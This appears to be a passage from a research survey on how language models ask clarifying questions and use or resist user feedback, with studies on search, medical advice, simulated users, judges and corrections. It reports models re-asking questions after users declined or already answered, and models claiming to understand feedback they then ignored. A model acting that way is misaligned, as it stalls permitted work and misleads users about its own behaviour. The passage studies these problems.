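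Krasakis and colleagues wrote a simple rule for deciding which parts of a clarifying exchange to add to the search. After a "yes", the system uses both the question and the answer. After a longer "no", it uses only the answer, and after a bare "no" or "I don't know", it uses neither. On held-out searches, ranking quality was 0.148 when the system ignored the clarification, 0.166 when it always used everything, and 0.171 with the rule, so most of the gain came from using the exchange at all.

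In *Estimating the Usefulness of Clarifying Questions and Answers for Conversational Search*, Sekulić, Łajewska and colleagues (2024) replaced the hand-written rule with a classifier. They labelled 150 exchanges according to whether the question, the answer, both or neither added useful information, and trained a small language model to make the same judgement. In about a third of the exchanges, neither the question nor the answer added useful information. For example, someone looking for hobby stores answered "No" when asked if they wanted to know the opening hours.

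The system passed only the useful parts to a second model that rewrote the search. It found 12% more of the relevant passages than a system with no clarification, and ranked them 3% better. When the classifier judged both the question and the answer useless, using them anyway made the top three results 13% worse than with no clarification. But over all conversations, Sekulić and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between filtering the exchanges and using everything.

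A current language model is unlikely to mistake "no" for interest in opening hours, so the size of these losses probably doesn't apply to current models. But a bare "no" still leaves every other possibility open, however well the system understands it, so a question with several plausible meanings should invite more than a yes or no.

Offering a choice of answers is one way to do that. In *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined quality ratings of the search engine Bing's clarifying questions, which come with answers to click on. In one of their two datasets, raters marked 65% of questions with two options as good, compared with 85% of those with five. However, the ratings measure satisfaction, and a user who is happy with the options may still pick the wrong one.

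### Medical details that people leave out

The people in these experiments only had to respond to a question. Someone who describes a problem in their own words also has to decide what to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, studied this in a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the British public. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, then said which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the person should do, such as stay at home or call an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

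When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. The gap was smaller for choosing the right course of action, which the models alone did in 56.3% of cases and people using them did in fewer than 44.2%.

Missing information explains part of the gap. In about half of a small sample of conversations, the participant's first message gave only some of the relevant details, although they had the whole scenario. But the models still named a relevant condition in most conversations, and participants often left it out of their final answer. Better questions from the model could recover the missing symptoms, but would not by themselves stop participants from leaving out the condition.

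Unlike these participants, patients with real symptoms know things about their condition that no scenario includes, but nobody has given them a one-page selection of the relevant facts. A patient who doesn't know that a stiff neck matters when they have a headache has no reason to bring it up.

### Why people give vague feedback or none

Estimates of how often people give a model feedback vary widely. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in 4% of them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend found it in about a third of the conversations they read by hand. The two studies used different conversations and methods, but in both, most conversations contained no feedback.

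To find out why, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used AI assistants for complex tasks such as coding and research. Many said that writing a useful correction took too much effort. They usually started by repeating or rewording the request, and several admitted to doing so out of laziness. Others could see that an answer was wrong but couldn't put the problem into words. One had trouble describing where elements of a chart should go, and another knew what they wanted but lacked the adjectives to describe it.

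Users left some errors uncorrected because they did not notice them. One participant checked only the general structure of an answer and called this "more of a gut check". Several of the less experienced users did not know they could give feedback.

Participants also stopped correcting a model when earlier corrections had failed. One gave up if the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice, and another abandoned a task that wasn't working after 15 to 20 minutes. Others started a new chat, switched to a different model or finished the work themselves. In a log, a conversation abandoned in frustration can look the same as one that ended because the user was satisfied. These reasons come from sixteen interviews, which are too few to show how common each one is.

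The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface meant to make feedback easier. Users can highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a step, or compare two versions side by side. The interface can also ask questions to help users turn a vague complaint into a specific request. Twenty people did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT.

| | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
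| Feedback tied to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that said what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that was clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Characters per feedback message | 242 | 585 |
| Rating of the finished text, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

All the differences in feedback were statistically significant except the one in clarity. Participants wrote more, and more of it was specific, but they still sent vague remarks such as "Need one more version". They rated the finished text about the same. Nine of the twenty participants felt the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them.

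More detailed feedback is also harder to keep giving. In Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues' *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, 136 people checked written descriptions of up to 100 short video clips in half an hour. Half of the descriptions contained errors. Depending on the group, participants answered yes or no, marked the wrong words, replaced the wrong words, or wrote whatever they liked.

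Answering yes or no was fastest. Free text scored highest for quality in the first three quarters of the session, but fell below both marking and replacing words in the last quarter. People were also writing it faster by then. Part of its early lead came from the scoring, which gave extra credit for accurate details missing from the original description. The later drop is more informative because the scoring didn't change. Shahriari and colleagues suggest using free text for short sessions and structured corrections for long ones.

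Their participants were mostly young adults working for course credit, with no stake in the result. Someone correcting their own report would presumably care more. But the researchers also excluded 13 people whose average quality was below 60%, so those who remained were more careful than the full group recruited.

### How models handle six kinds of reply

A model that has asked a clarifying question needs to judge whether the reply is good enough to act on. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,020 ambiguous requests, each paired with a clarifying question. A language model wrote six replies to each question, one of each type in the table below. The tested model then had to choose between answering and asking again. It should answer after a precise reply, and also after a refusal, because the user has declined to say more. It should ask again after the other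 four types.

| Type of reply | Right next step | Average of ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Answer | 65.8% | 36.8% | 96.6% |
| Partial or vague | Ask again | 77.3% | 94.8% | 36.5% |
| Off-topic | Ask again | 83.5% | 96.1% | 60.3% |
| Contradictory | Ask again | 78.9% | 91.9% | 42.4% |
| Factually wrong | Ask again | 73.3% | 93.7% | 38.8% |
| Refusal | Answer | 44.4% | 35.6% | 72.9% |
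| All six | | 70.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |

Models did worst with refusals, where the user declined to clarify or told them to get on with it. On average, they asked again more than half the time. Luo and colleagues conclude that models generally answer too early, especially later in a conversation, but in these results models also asked unnecessary questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked another question after 63% of precise replies, even though it already had the information it needed.

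A program that always asked another question would score 66.7% overall, only about four points below the average model, because asking again is the right choice for four of the six types. The ranking of the models depends on weighting each type equally, whereas most of the shoppers' answers in the product-search experiment were correct. As a rough illustration, if replies matched those of the first group of shoppers (73.1% precise, 17.3% factually wrong and 9.6% vague), Claude Sonnet 4.5 would make the right choice 52% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B, the lowest scorer of the ten models, would do so 81% of the time.

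That calculation still overstates how well the models do, because the benchmark's wrong replies are clearly wrong. The researchers give the example of a user who says that Paris is the capital of Germany. But when a shopper says that a product has a feature it lacks, nothing in the conversation exposes the mistake, so the model has no reason to ask again. The benchmark also scores only the decision to ask or answer, and a model that decides correctly may still answer badly.

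Luo and colleagues improved the decisions with ClarifyAgent, a method that tracks what information is still missing and predicts which of the six types of user is replying. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 71.2% to 88.4%, and its score on refusals from 44.4% to 81.7%. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because it uses the same six categories that the researchers used to generate the replies. Real replies often mix types, as when someone gives a precise date and a vague budget.

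### How simulated users differ from people

ClarifyMT-Bench includes bad replies, but in most tests of clarifying questions, the simulated user knows the right answer and gives it when asked. To check how much this matters, two groups of researchers replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench's retail and airline tasks with people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks and had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the customer-service agent throughout. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

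Other researchers had trained four smaller models to imitate users or human conversation. The agent succeeded less often with these models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models' difficulty following instructions, not to greater realism. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

The simulators also wrote differently from people, as GPT-4o's messages illustrate:

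| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A simulated customer might give its name, email address, order number and a date in its first message, where a person would say they need help with a return and wait for questions. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators tended to politely suggest another approach. Tests with simulated users therefore contain fewer blunt corrections than an agent would get from real people. The researchers counted these behaviours by matching words across whole conversations, so the figures are approximate and aren't limited to reactions to mistakes.

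In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and human customers on the same tasks. They first ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks at each level of success, from zero to five successes. The agent's average success rate on these 18 tasks was therefore 50% with simulated customers. It was 45.2% when Americans played the customer.

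That average gap is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On tasks where the agent always failed with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Five runs are a noisy measure of difficulty, so some shift towards the middle is to be expected. But if the tasks' true success rates were evenly spread between 0% and 100%, an agent that failed all five runs of a task would succeed on the next run only about 14% of the time, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A simulator may also misinterpret a task the same way in every run, whereas different people make different mistakes.

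The simulation also predicted success rates better for some groups than for others. Speakers of Standard American English had a success rate of 50.6%, almost exactly the simulated average. The rate was 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and 33.4% among those aged 55 and over, a group of only 22 people. Young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43% and 47%, with no statistically significant differences between countries.

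Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to find the main source of each failure. With people, it was the user in 62.2% of cases and the agent in 24.5%. With simulated customers, it was the user in 40.0% and the agent in 48.9%. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would find the agent's errors but could miss many of the misunderstandings and half-followed instructions that occur with real customers.

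Both studies suggest that simulation usually makes an agent look better than it would with people, although it can make the hardest tasks look harder than they are. Zhou and colleagues think agents look better partly because simulators volunteer information, so the agent doesn't have to ask for it. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, offer evidence against that explanation. They had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks from a later version of τ-bench, with GPT-5.5 as the agent, and used another model to check whether each simulator had followed its instructions. The most common violation was giving information before the agent had asked for it. When this happened, the agent's success rate was only about 4 points lower on average.

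Early disclosure changes what a test measures. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked slightly fewer questions when the customer had volunteered information. It got the same score without having to find out what it needed, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence that an agent knows when to ask. Overall, the simulator violated its instructions in some way in 24.4% of successful conversations. The study had no human participants, and even a simulator that follows its instructions perfectly may still not behave like a person.

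The choice of simulator also matters. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, the same agent's average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the customer. This 15-point range is close to the 14-point gap that Zhou and colleagues found between people and the most favourable simulators.

Telling a simulator to act more like a person does not reliably make it more humanlike. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions based on their findings, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

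## What user feedback adds to an answer

A model often gives a better second answer after receiving feedback, but the feedback may not be the reason. If the museum assistant changes its answer to "closed on Mondays" after the user objects, it might have made the same change if someone had simply told it to check its work.

The fairest way to measure what feedback adds is to have the same model revise the same answer twice, once with the feedback and once without it, and compare the two revisions. Comparing the revision made with feedback to the original answer overstates the benefit, because the difference includes improvements the model would have made on a second attempt anyway. Telling the model only that it failed isn't a neutral baseline either, because that is already feedback, and on a yes-or-no question it reveals the answer.

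### Rewriting answers from real conversations

Liu and colleagues found little benefit from feedback in two public collections of real conversations. In LMSYS, people mostly chat with models to evaluate them, while in WildChat they use GPT models for everyday tasks. They used GPT-4o-mini to find messages that expressed dissatisfaction with an answer. The model then wrote two new answers to each original request: a rewrite based on the request, the old answer and the user's feedback, and a fresh answer based only on the request.

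A reward model, which is trained to score answers the way people would, compared the results. It scored each answer twice, once with the user's feedback in its prompt and once without.

| Comparison | LMSYS, scored with feedback | LMSYS, scored without | WildChat, scored with feedback | WildChat, scored without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer beats the original | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Rewrite beats the original | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
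| Rewrite beats the fresh answer | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

Both kinds of new answer usually beat the original when the reward model was given the feedback. But the rewrite never did better than the fresh answer overall, and it lost heavily when the reward model was given only the request.

Liu and colleagues trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers at a time. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench. WildBench prompts are more complex and about five times as long. Higher scores are better on both benchmarks, but their scales differ.

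| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, trained on fresh answers | MT-Bench, trained on rewrites | WildBench, trained on fresh answers | WildBench, trained on rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on the rewrites worked better in three of four cases on MT-Bench but worse in all four on WildBench. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had before this training. One explanation from Liu and colleagues is that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

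These results are a good reason not to rewrite an old answer if a stronger model can write a new one from scratch. They are weaker evidence on whether the feedback itself was useful, because the rewrite used an old answer as well as the feedback. That answer came from a weaker model, most often Vicuna-13B in the LMSYS conversations, and the rewrite may have kept some of its faults. The feedback was also about the weaker model's mistakes, many of which GPT-4o-mini would probably not have made.

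Some of the noise also came from the prompt used to find feedback. When the researchers tested it on conversations they had labelled by hand, 39% of the messages it flagged as feedback contained none. A rewrite based on one of those messages was meant to fix a complaint the user never made.

### Planting errors in good answers

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that feedback is useful but that the usual evaluations fail to show this. They had a model revise the same flawed answer with and without feedback. They planted the errors so that they would know what was wrong with each answer. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard prompts, such as programming problems and logic puzzles, and had Gemini 3 Flash make four copies of each answer, with a different kind of error in each copy.

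The same model wrote the three levels of feedback, imitating a user who types quickly. If a program had a reversed condition, the most detailed feedback might be "It should be True, not False", the middle level "Check your if statement", and the vaguest "Nope."

Human annotators checked 64 of the damaged answers and judged 92% of them wrong. In creative writing, only 59% of the damaged answers were clearly wrong, so the main results exclude creative writing.

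Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the damaged answers. Without feedback, they received only the conversation and the answer, and had to look for gaps and inaccuracies. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the planted error. The table gives the share of errors fixed without feedback and with the most detailed feedback.

| Planted error | Example | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
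|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect reversed | Higher interest rates cause inflation, instead of responding to it | 87% → 97% | 53% → 79% |
| Crucial detail deleted | A command to delete inactive users now deletes all users | 85% → 95% | 48% → 79% |
| Name swapped | The code loads the wrong library | 85% → 95% | 47% → 83% |
| Logic reversed | Installation proceeds only if the user is not an administrator | 89% → 96% | 49% → 82% |
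| Average | | 86.3% → 95.6% | 49.2% → 80.8% |

The study's text gives somewhat lower averages for Qwen3-8B than the table does, 42.7% and 77.9%, but the table's averages match the figures for the four kinds of error. Either way, feedback helped with every kind of error.

Qwen3-8B gained more than three times as many points as Gemini, mainly because it had more errors left to fix. Feedback cut the share of unfixed errors from 13.7% to 4.4% for Gemini and from 50.8% to 19.2% for Qwen, a reduction of roughly two thirds for each. Gemini may have scored high without feedback partly because it had planted the errors itself, which could make them easier for it to find.

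A third model, GPT-OSS-20B, benefited much less. In a smaller test with about 400 damaged answers, it fixed 48.5% of errors without feedback and 54.7% with it. The feedback named the fix, but the model still left nearly half of the errors in place, so it must often have failed to use the feedback. The next section discusses this problem.

### What "resolved" means in a real conversation

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70% of the issues without feedback and 89% with it, and Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%. Compared with the results for planted errors, Gemini's gain was about twice as large and Qwen's was somewhat smaller, but both gains are weaker evidence that the answers improved.

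The main reason is how resolution was judged. The checking model read the user's feedback and judged whether the revision did what the feedback asked. When the error was planted, the feedback is correct by design, so a revision that follows it fixes the answer. But a real user may be wrong. If a user wrongly says the maritime museum is closed on Mondays, an assistant that changes its answer to "closed" has resolved the issue by this measure but made the answer worse.

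The measure also favours the revision made with feedback. If a user complains that a chart has no label on its vertical axis, a model that has read the complaint will probably add one. A model that hasn't read it may make some other improvement, which the measure doesn't count. Even so, Gemini missed 30% of what users asked for when it had to guess, so users were supplying something it didn't come up with itself. But the test measures how often a model complies with feedback, not how often the answer becomes more accurate.

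The measurements are also unreliable. The researchers checked the automatic verdicts against human annotations using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for 63 examples from real conversations. Random mistakes by the checking model would make the benefit of feedback look smaller than it is, while a tendency to approve any revision that echoed the user's words would make it look larger.

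The results cover only the 47.9% of the feedback that a model had classified as applying to everyone, because the researchers dropped personal preferences. Following a preference may well satisfy the person who stated it, but this test doesn't measure that.

The results from planted errors are better evidence than those from real conversations that accurate feedback helps a model fix mistakes it would otherwise miss. The results from real conversations suggest that models can also act on the messy remarks people write, but they don't show how often those remarks were right.

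### Automatic judges that prefer the unrepaired answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that feedback helps and that other researchers didn't notice because they relied on automatic judges, models that compare two answers and choose the better one. Don-Yehiya's team had one such judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the revisions made with and without feedback. Its prompt contained the two revisions and the conversation up to the user's request, but not the feedback.

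| Judge's choice | Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | Real feedback, Gemini 3 Flash | Real feedback, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision with feedback | 27% | 51% | 33% | 35% |
| Revision without feedback | 38% | 34% | 55% | 52% |
| Tie | 35% | 15% | 12% | 13% |
| Chose the revision with feedback when only that one resolved the issue | 55% | 81% | 34% | 54% |

The judge preferred the revisions made without feedback in three of the four columns. These preferences may not be mistakes, since both revisions may have fixed the error and the one made without feedback may be better written. The last row is a clearer test of the judge because it covers only pairs in which only the revision with feedback resolved the issue. For Gemini's revisions of planted errors, the judge chose the repaired answer in only 55% of these pairs.

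When an original answer and its damaged copy differed only in the planted error, the judge chose the original at least 96% of the time. Comparing two separate revisions is harder because they differ in many other ways. Models without feedback made more changes to style, such as tone and formatting, and the judge seems to have favoured those changes.

A follow-up test supports this explanation. The researchers took revisions made without feedback that had missed the error and had Gemini revise them again, once with feedback and once without. The judge preferred the version without feedback in 57% of cases and the version with feedback in 29%. Even in the 123 cases where only the version with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose it just 34% of the time.

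Judges also had more trouble with errors that they would have struggled to fix themselves. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of Qwen's revisions, one written with feedback and one without, in which only the revision written with feedback had fixed the error. It chose the corrected revision in 88% of cases where it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and in 72% of cases where it had needed feedback. Judges may therefore be least reliable on the errors that models need feedback to fix. The effect is much weaker when the judge is far more capable than the model revising the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the corrected revision 95% of the time when judging GPT-OSS-20B's revisions.

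The lowest figure in the table, 34% for Gemini's revisions of real conversations, probably overstates how often the judge was wrong. It depends on the same unreliable verdicts about which issues a revision had resolved. The judge also wasn't shown what the user had complained about, and the revision it chose may sometimes have been the better reply to the original request. Human verdicts would help settle this, but the annotators found the long answers too hard to compare.

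Judge error can explain only part of what Liu and colleagues found. It could explain why the rewrites lost badly when the reward model was not given the feedback. But the rewrites won only 48% and 44% of comparisons even when the reward model was given it. The more likely explanation for those results is that a strong model's fresh answer already avoided most of the weaker model's mistakes. Neither study tested a strong model given the request and the feedback but not the old answer, which would show whether the feedback or the old answer was limiting the quality of the rewrites.

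### Feedback to an agent that operates a computer

A program can check the results of some tasks, so no judge is needed. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, such as adding a row to a spreadsheet, with scripts that check the outcomes. They ran each task three times under four conditions.

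In the first condition, the agent received the original instructions. In the second, it received instructions that the researchers had clarified in advance. In the other two, it started with the original instructions and could retry up to five times after failing. With a bare retry, the agent learned only that its attempt had failed and was asked to try again. With targeted feedback, a simulated user also explained what was wrong.

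| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 57.6% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
| Instructions clarified first | 68.1% | 73.1% | 55.5% |
| Bare retries | 64.5% | 73.2% | 62.3% |
| Retries with targeted feedback | 73.0% | 77.4% | 72.7% |

For the agent built on GPT-5, targeted feedback raised success by 15.4 points over the original instructions. Bare retries gave 6.9 of those points, so the content of the feedback accounts for the other 8.5, or a little over half. The content's share was similar for Claude (58%) and Kimi (47%). Targeted feedback also made GPT-5 more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed in all three runs from 45.4% with the original instructions to 63.2%.

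GPT-5 did better with a single attempt after the instructions were clarified in advance than with bare retries. Claude did about equally well with either, and Kimi did better with bare retries. Extra attempts presumably help more than clearer instructions when a model understands a task but often fails to carry it out.

These gains are an upper bound on what real users could achieve. The simulated user had access to evaluation signals and a record of what the agent had done, and it was instructed to name the exact values, file names or formats that were wrong. Its feedback reflected what the checking script required, and it never overlooked a failure. Even the bare retry depended on a reliable report that the task had failed, which a busy person may not provide.

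The clarified instructions also drew on the checking scripts, and sometimes they reflected a quirk of the test instead of what the user wanted. In one task, a user asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in a district of Shenzhen, but the script mistakenly accepted only a document with exactly three. The clarified version asked for three addresses, though a real user who wanted five would have had no reason to do so. With that change, the agent went from failing all three runs to passing all three.

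### Feedback about what is in an image

Visual grounding means linking words to the right part of an image. In *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), Liao, Mahmood and colleagues marked a region of a picture, such as a sink in a crowded bathroom, and asked models what it showed. The pictures came from ADE20k, a dataset with 150 object categories. After the model's first answer, the researchers told it either whether the answer was right (binary feedback) or what the correct category was (class-label feedback). Both kinds of feedback were perfectly accurate.

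The researchers also tested feedback that the model generated itself. In one version, they asked the model to review and refine its answer. In the other, they gave the model a cropped image of the object and asked it to answer yes or no to whether its label fitted. If it answered no, it tried again.

| Feedback | LLaVA-1.5 | ViP-LLaVA | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 35.9% | 16.0% |
| Binary, one round | 41.0% | 40.4% | 16.3% |
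| Binary with improved prompts, one round | 45.4% | 45.2% | 19.5% |
| Binary with improved prompts, five rounds | 53.2% | 53.1% | 22.1% |
| Class label, one round | 94.8% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| Model checks a cropped image, five rounds | 40.3% | 36.5% | 18.6% |
| Model reviews its own answer, three rounds | 28.5% | 25.7% | 9.1% |

Binary feedback helped more when the researchers circled the object in red and began the model's reply with a phrase that directed it to the feedback. But even after five rounds of it, the models performed far worse than they did with a single class label. Even with the correct label in the prompt, ViP-LLaVA was right only 75% of the time. Some of those errors may come from the scoring, which matched each free-text answer to the category with the closest meaning.

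All three models did worse when simply asked to review their answers, because they changed too many right ones. A second attempt alone therefore cannot explain the gain from accurate feedback here. Checking a cropped image worked better, because it gave the model a narrower question and a clearer view, but it improved results by at most 4.4 points. GPT-4V showed the same pattern over three rounds. It started at 40.4% and ended at 53.3% with accurate binary feedback, 42.4% with its own yes-or-no checks, and 23.0% when it reviewed its answers.

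Later work with richer feedback also found that the source of the feedback matters. *VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,645 answers to questions about images, each with the model's reasoning. Human experts marked every step of the reasoning as right or wrong and explained the errors. Models then revised the answers using either the experts' critiques or their own. The score is the percentage of wrong answers they corrected minus the percentage of right answers they made wrong.

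| Model | With human critiques | With its own critiques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.0 | 24.9 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 40.3 | −8.7 |

When humans wrote the critiques, explaining each faulty step consistently worked better than only marking answers right or wrong, but when models wrote them, the extra detail sometimes lowered the score. The models often failed to notice that an earlier answer had misread the image, and they tended to approve wrong steps. Wu and colleagues reduced both problems by having the model turn each claim into a question and check it against the image. This raised GPT-4o's score with its own critiques to 34.9, less than half its score with human critiques.

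A poor explanation can help a model less than no explanation. *InterFeedback* (Zhao, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested ten small models on questions they had answered wrongly. A stronger model told them either only that they were wrong or also why. On a set of visual mathematics problems, MiniCPM-V corrected 17% of its mistakes when given explanations from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 25% when told only that its answers were wrong. Gemini had answered all of these questions correctly, so knowing the answer did not guarantee a useful explanation.

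The same tests show that guessing can easily be mistaken for learning from feedback. On MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions, the ten models corrected an average of 30% of their mistakes after GPT-4o told them only that they were wrong. When a question has four options, a model that rules out the rejected one and picks at random among the rest will be right 33% of the time. The models may therefore have learned only which option to avoid. When GPT-4o gave an explanation, they corrected an average of 38%.

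Human feedback did not solve every task either. Zhao and colleagues had a trained person give increasingly explicit hints to four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, on 120 tasks. After two rounds of hints, 30% to 40% of the tasks remained unsolved. Most were visual logic puzzles, which were already hard for these models, and today's models are considerably stronger.

Feedback about an image can also be another image. In *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model points to a place in a table or chart and receives a close-up of that spot with a red marker on it. It can then move the marker or keep its answer. Nobody tells the model whether it is right, so the method depends on the model being able to see when the marker is in the wrong place.

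### Which part of the feedback helps

Users can tell a model that something is wrong, what is wrong, and what the right version is. One can estimate how much each piece of information adds by comparing the three levels in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment.

| Feedback | Example | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | "Nope." | 89.7% | 59.5% |
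| What is wrong | "Check your if statement." | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | "It should be True, not False." | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling Qwen3-8B that something was wrong produced about a third of the total gain, pointing out the problem added a fifth, and giving the fix added almost half. For Gemini, each piece contributed roughly a third. The two vaguer levels of feedback were tested on only 400 answers per model, so Gemini's differences of about 3 points are imprecise.

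Giving the model the correct answer matters far more when there are many possible answers. With 150 object categories to choose from, LLaVA-1.5 gained 59 points when given the correct label but only 5 when told just whether its answer was right. Ruling out "bathtub" still leaves 149 categories, while on a true-or-false question, ruling out one answer reveals the other. Telling a model only that it is wrong is therefore most useful when few alternatives remain or when the model can find the mistake once it knows to look.

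Most of the gain thus comes from specific, accurate information that the model lacks, about either where the mistake is or what should replace it. The interviews in the previous section showed that users often can't supply the replacement, but they may still be able to point to the part that looks wrong. In the planted-error tests, pointing to the error alone gave Gemini about two thirds of the benefit of the full correction, and Qwen about half.

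## Ignoring right corrections and accepting wrong ones

When a user corrects a model, the model can fail by keeping a wrong answer after a right correction or by giving up a right answer after a wrong one. Researchers mostly study the two failures separately, but in experiments that measure both, models less prone to one tend to be more prone to the other.

### Ten rounds of near-ideal feedback

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much models learn from near-ideal feedback. A model tries a problem. If it fails, a second model with access to a near-complete correct answer writes feedback on that attempt, and the first model tries again, for up to ten rounds. The problems included competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA), general exam questions (MMLU-Pro) and trivia. The models tested included Claude 3.7 with extended thinking.

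The models improved with feedback, but they consistently levelled off below the score they would have reached by using all of it. To find out why, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini read the full record of each problem that Claude 3.7 still got wrong after ten rounds. On MMLU-Pro, the model had failed to use good feedback in 63% to 65% of these cases. The share was about 72% for trivia, 86% to 100% for GPQA and 100% for AIME. In most of the remaining cases, the feedback itself was wrong, unclear or irrelevant. Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels in a sample. The GPQA figures may rest on very few problems, since the lower one, 85.7% before rounding, is six out of seven. On MMLU-Pro, better feedback could have fixed at most about a third of the remaining failures.

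GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt, even if it ignored the explanations. A model that was still wrong after ten rounds must have repeated a rejected answer or given no valid answer. But when the researchers asked, the models claimed to understand the feedback more than 95% of the time and to be willing to update more than 96% of the time.

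Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for this resistance. Models were no more resistant on questions about well-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, or on problems that needed more steps of reasoning. Different models also kept failing on different questions, so the cause was not a set of unusually confusing problems. Making the models' answers more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that the model had already tried worked better, but scores still fell short of the target.

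Confidence was the only factor that predicted resistance to feedback. The researchers measured it by sampling 50 answers to each question and checking how much they varied. Feedback fixed almost none of the initial errors when the answers were nearly all the same, but 40% to 80% when they varied more. However, the researchers took these samples with the feedback already in the prompt, so a model that repeated its old answer 50 times counted as confident and had also, by definition, resisted the feedback. The measure therefore partly describes the resistance it is meant to explain.

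These results are compatible with those of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who found that detailed feedback let Gemini 3 Flash fix almost all the small errors planted in good answers. In *Feedback Friction*, the model had to repair its own failed attempt at a problem, and it may sometimes have understood the feedback but been unable to apply it.

### Clarifications that come after the model has committed

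A clarification can also fail because the model has already settled on a different meaning. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes a board meeting and writes in an upbeat, strategic tone. The user then explains that the review is an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why a rollout failed. The assistant adds root causes and remedies but still plays down the failure and leaves the technical details vague.

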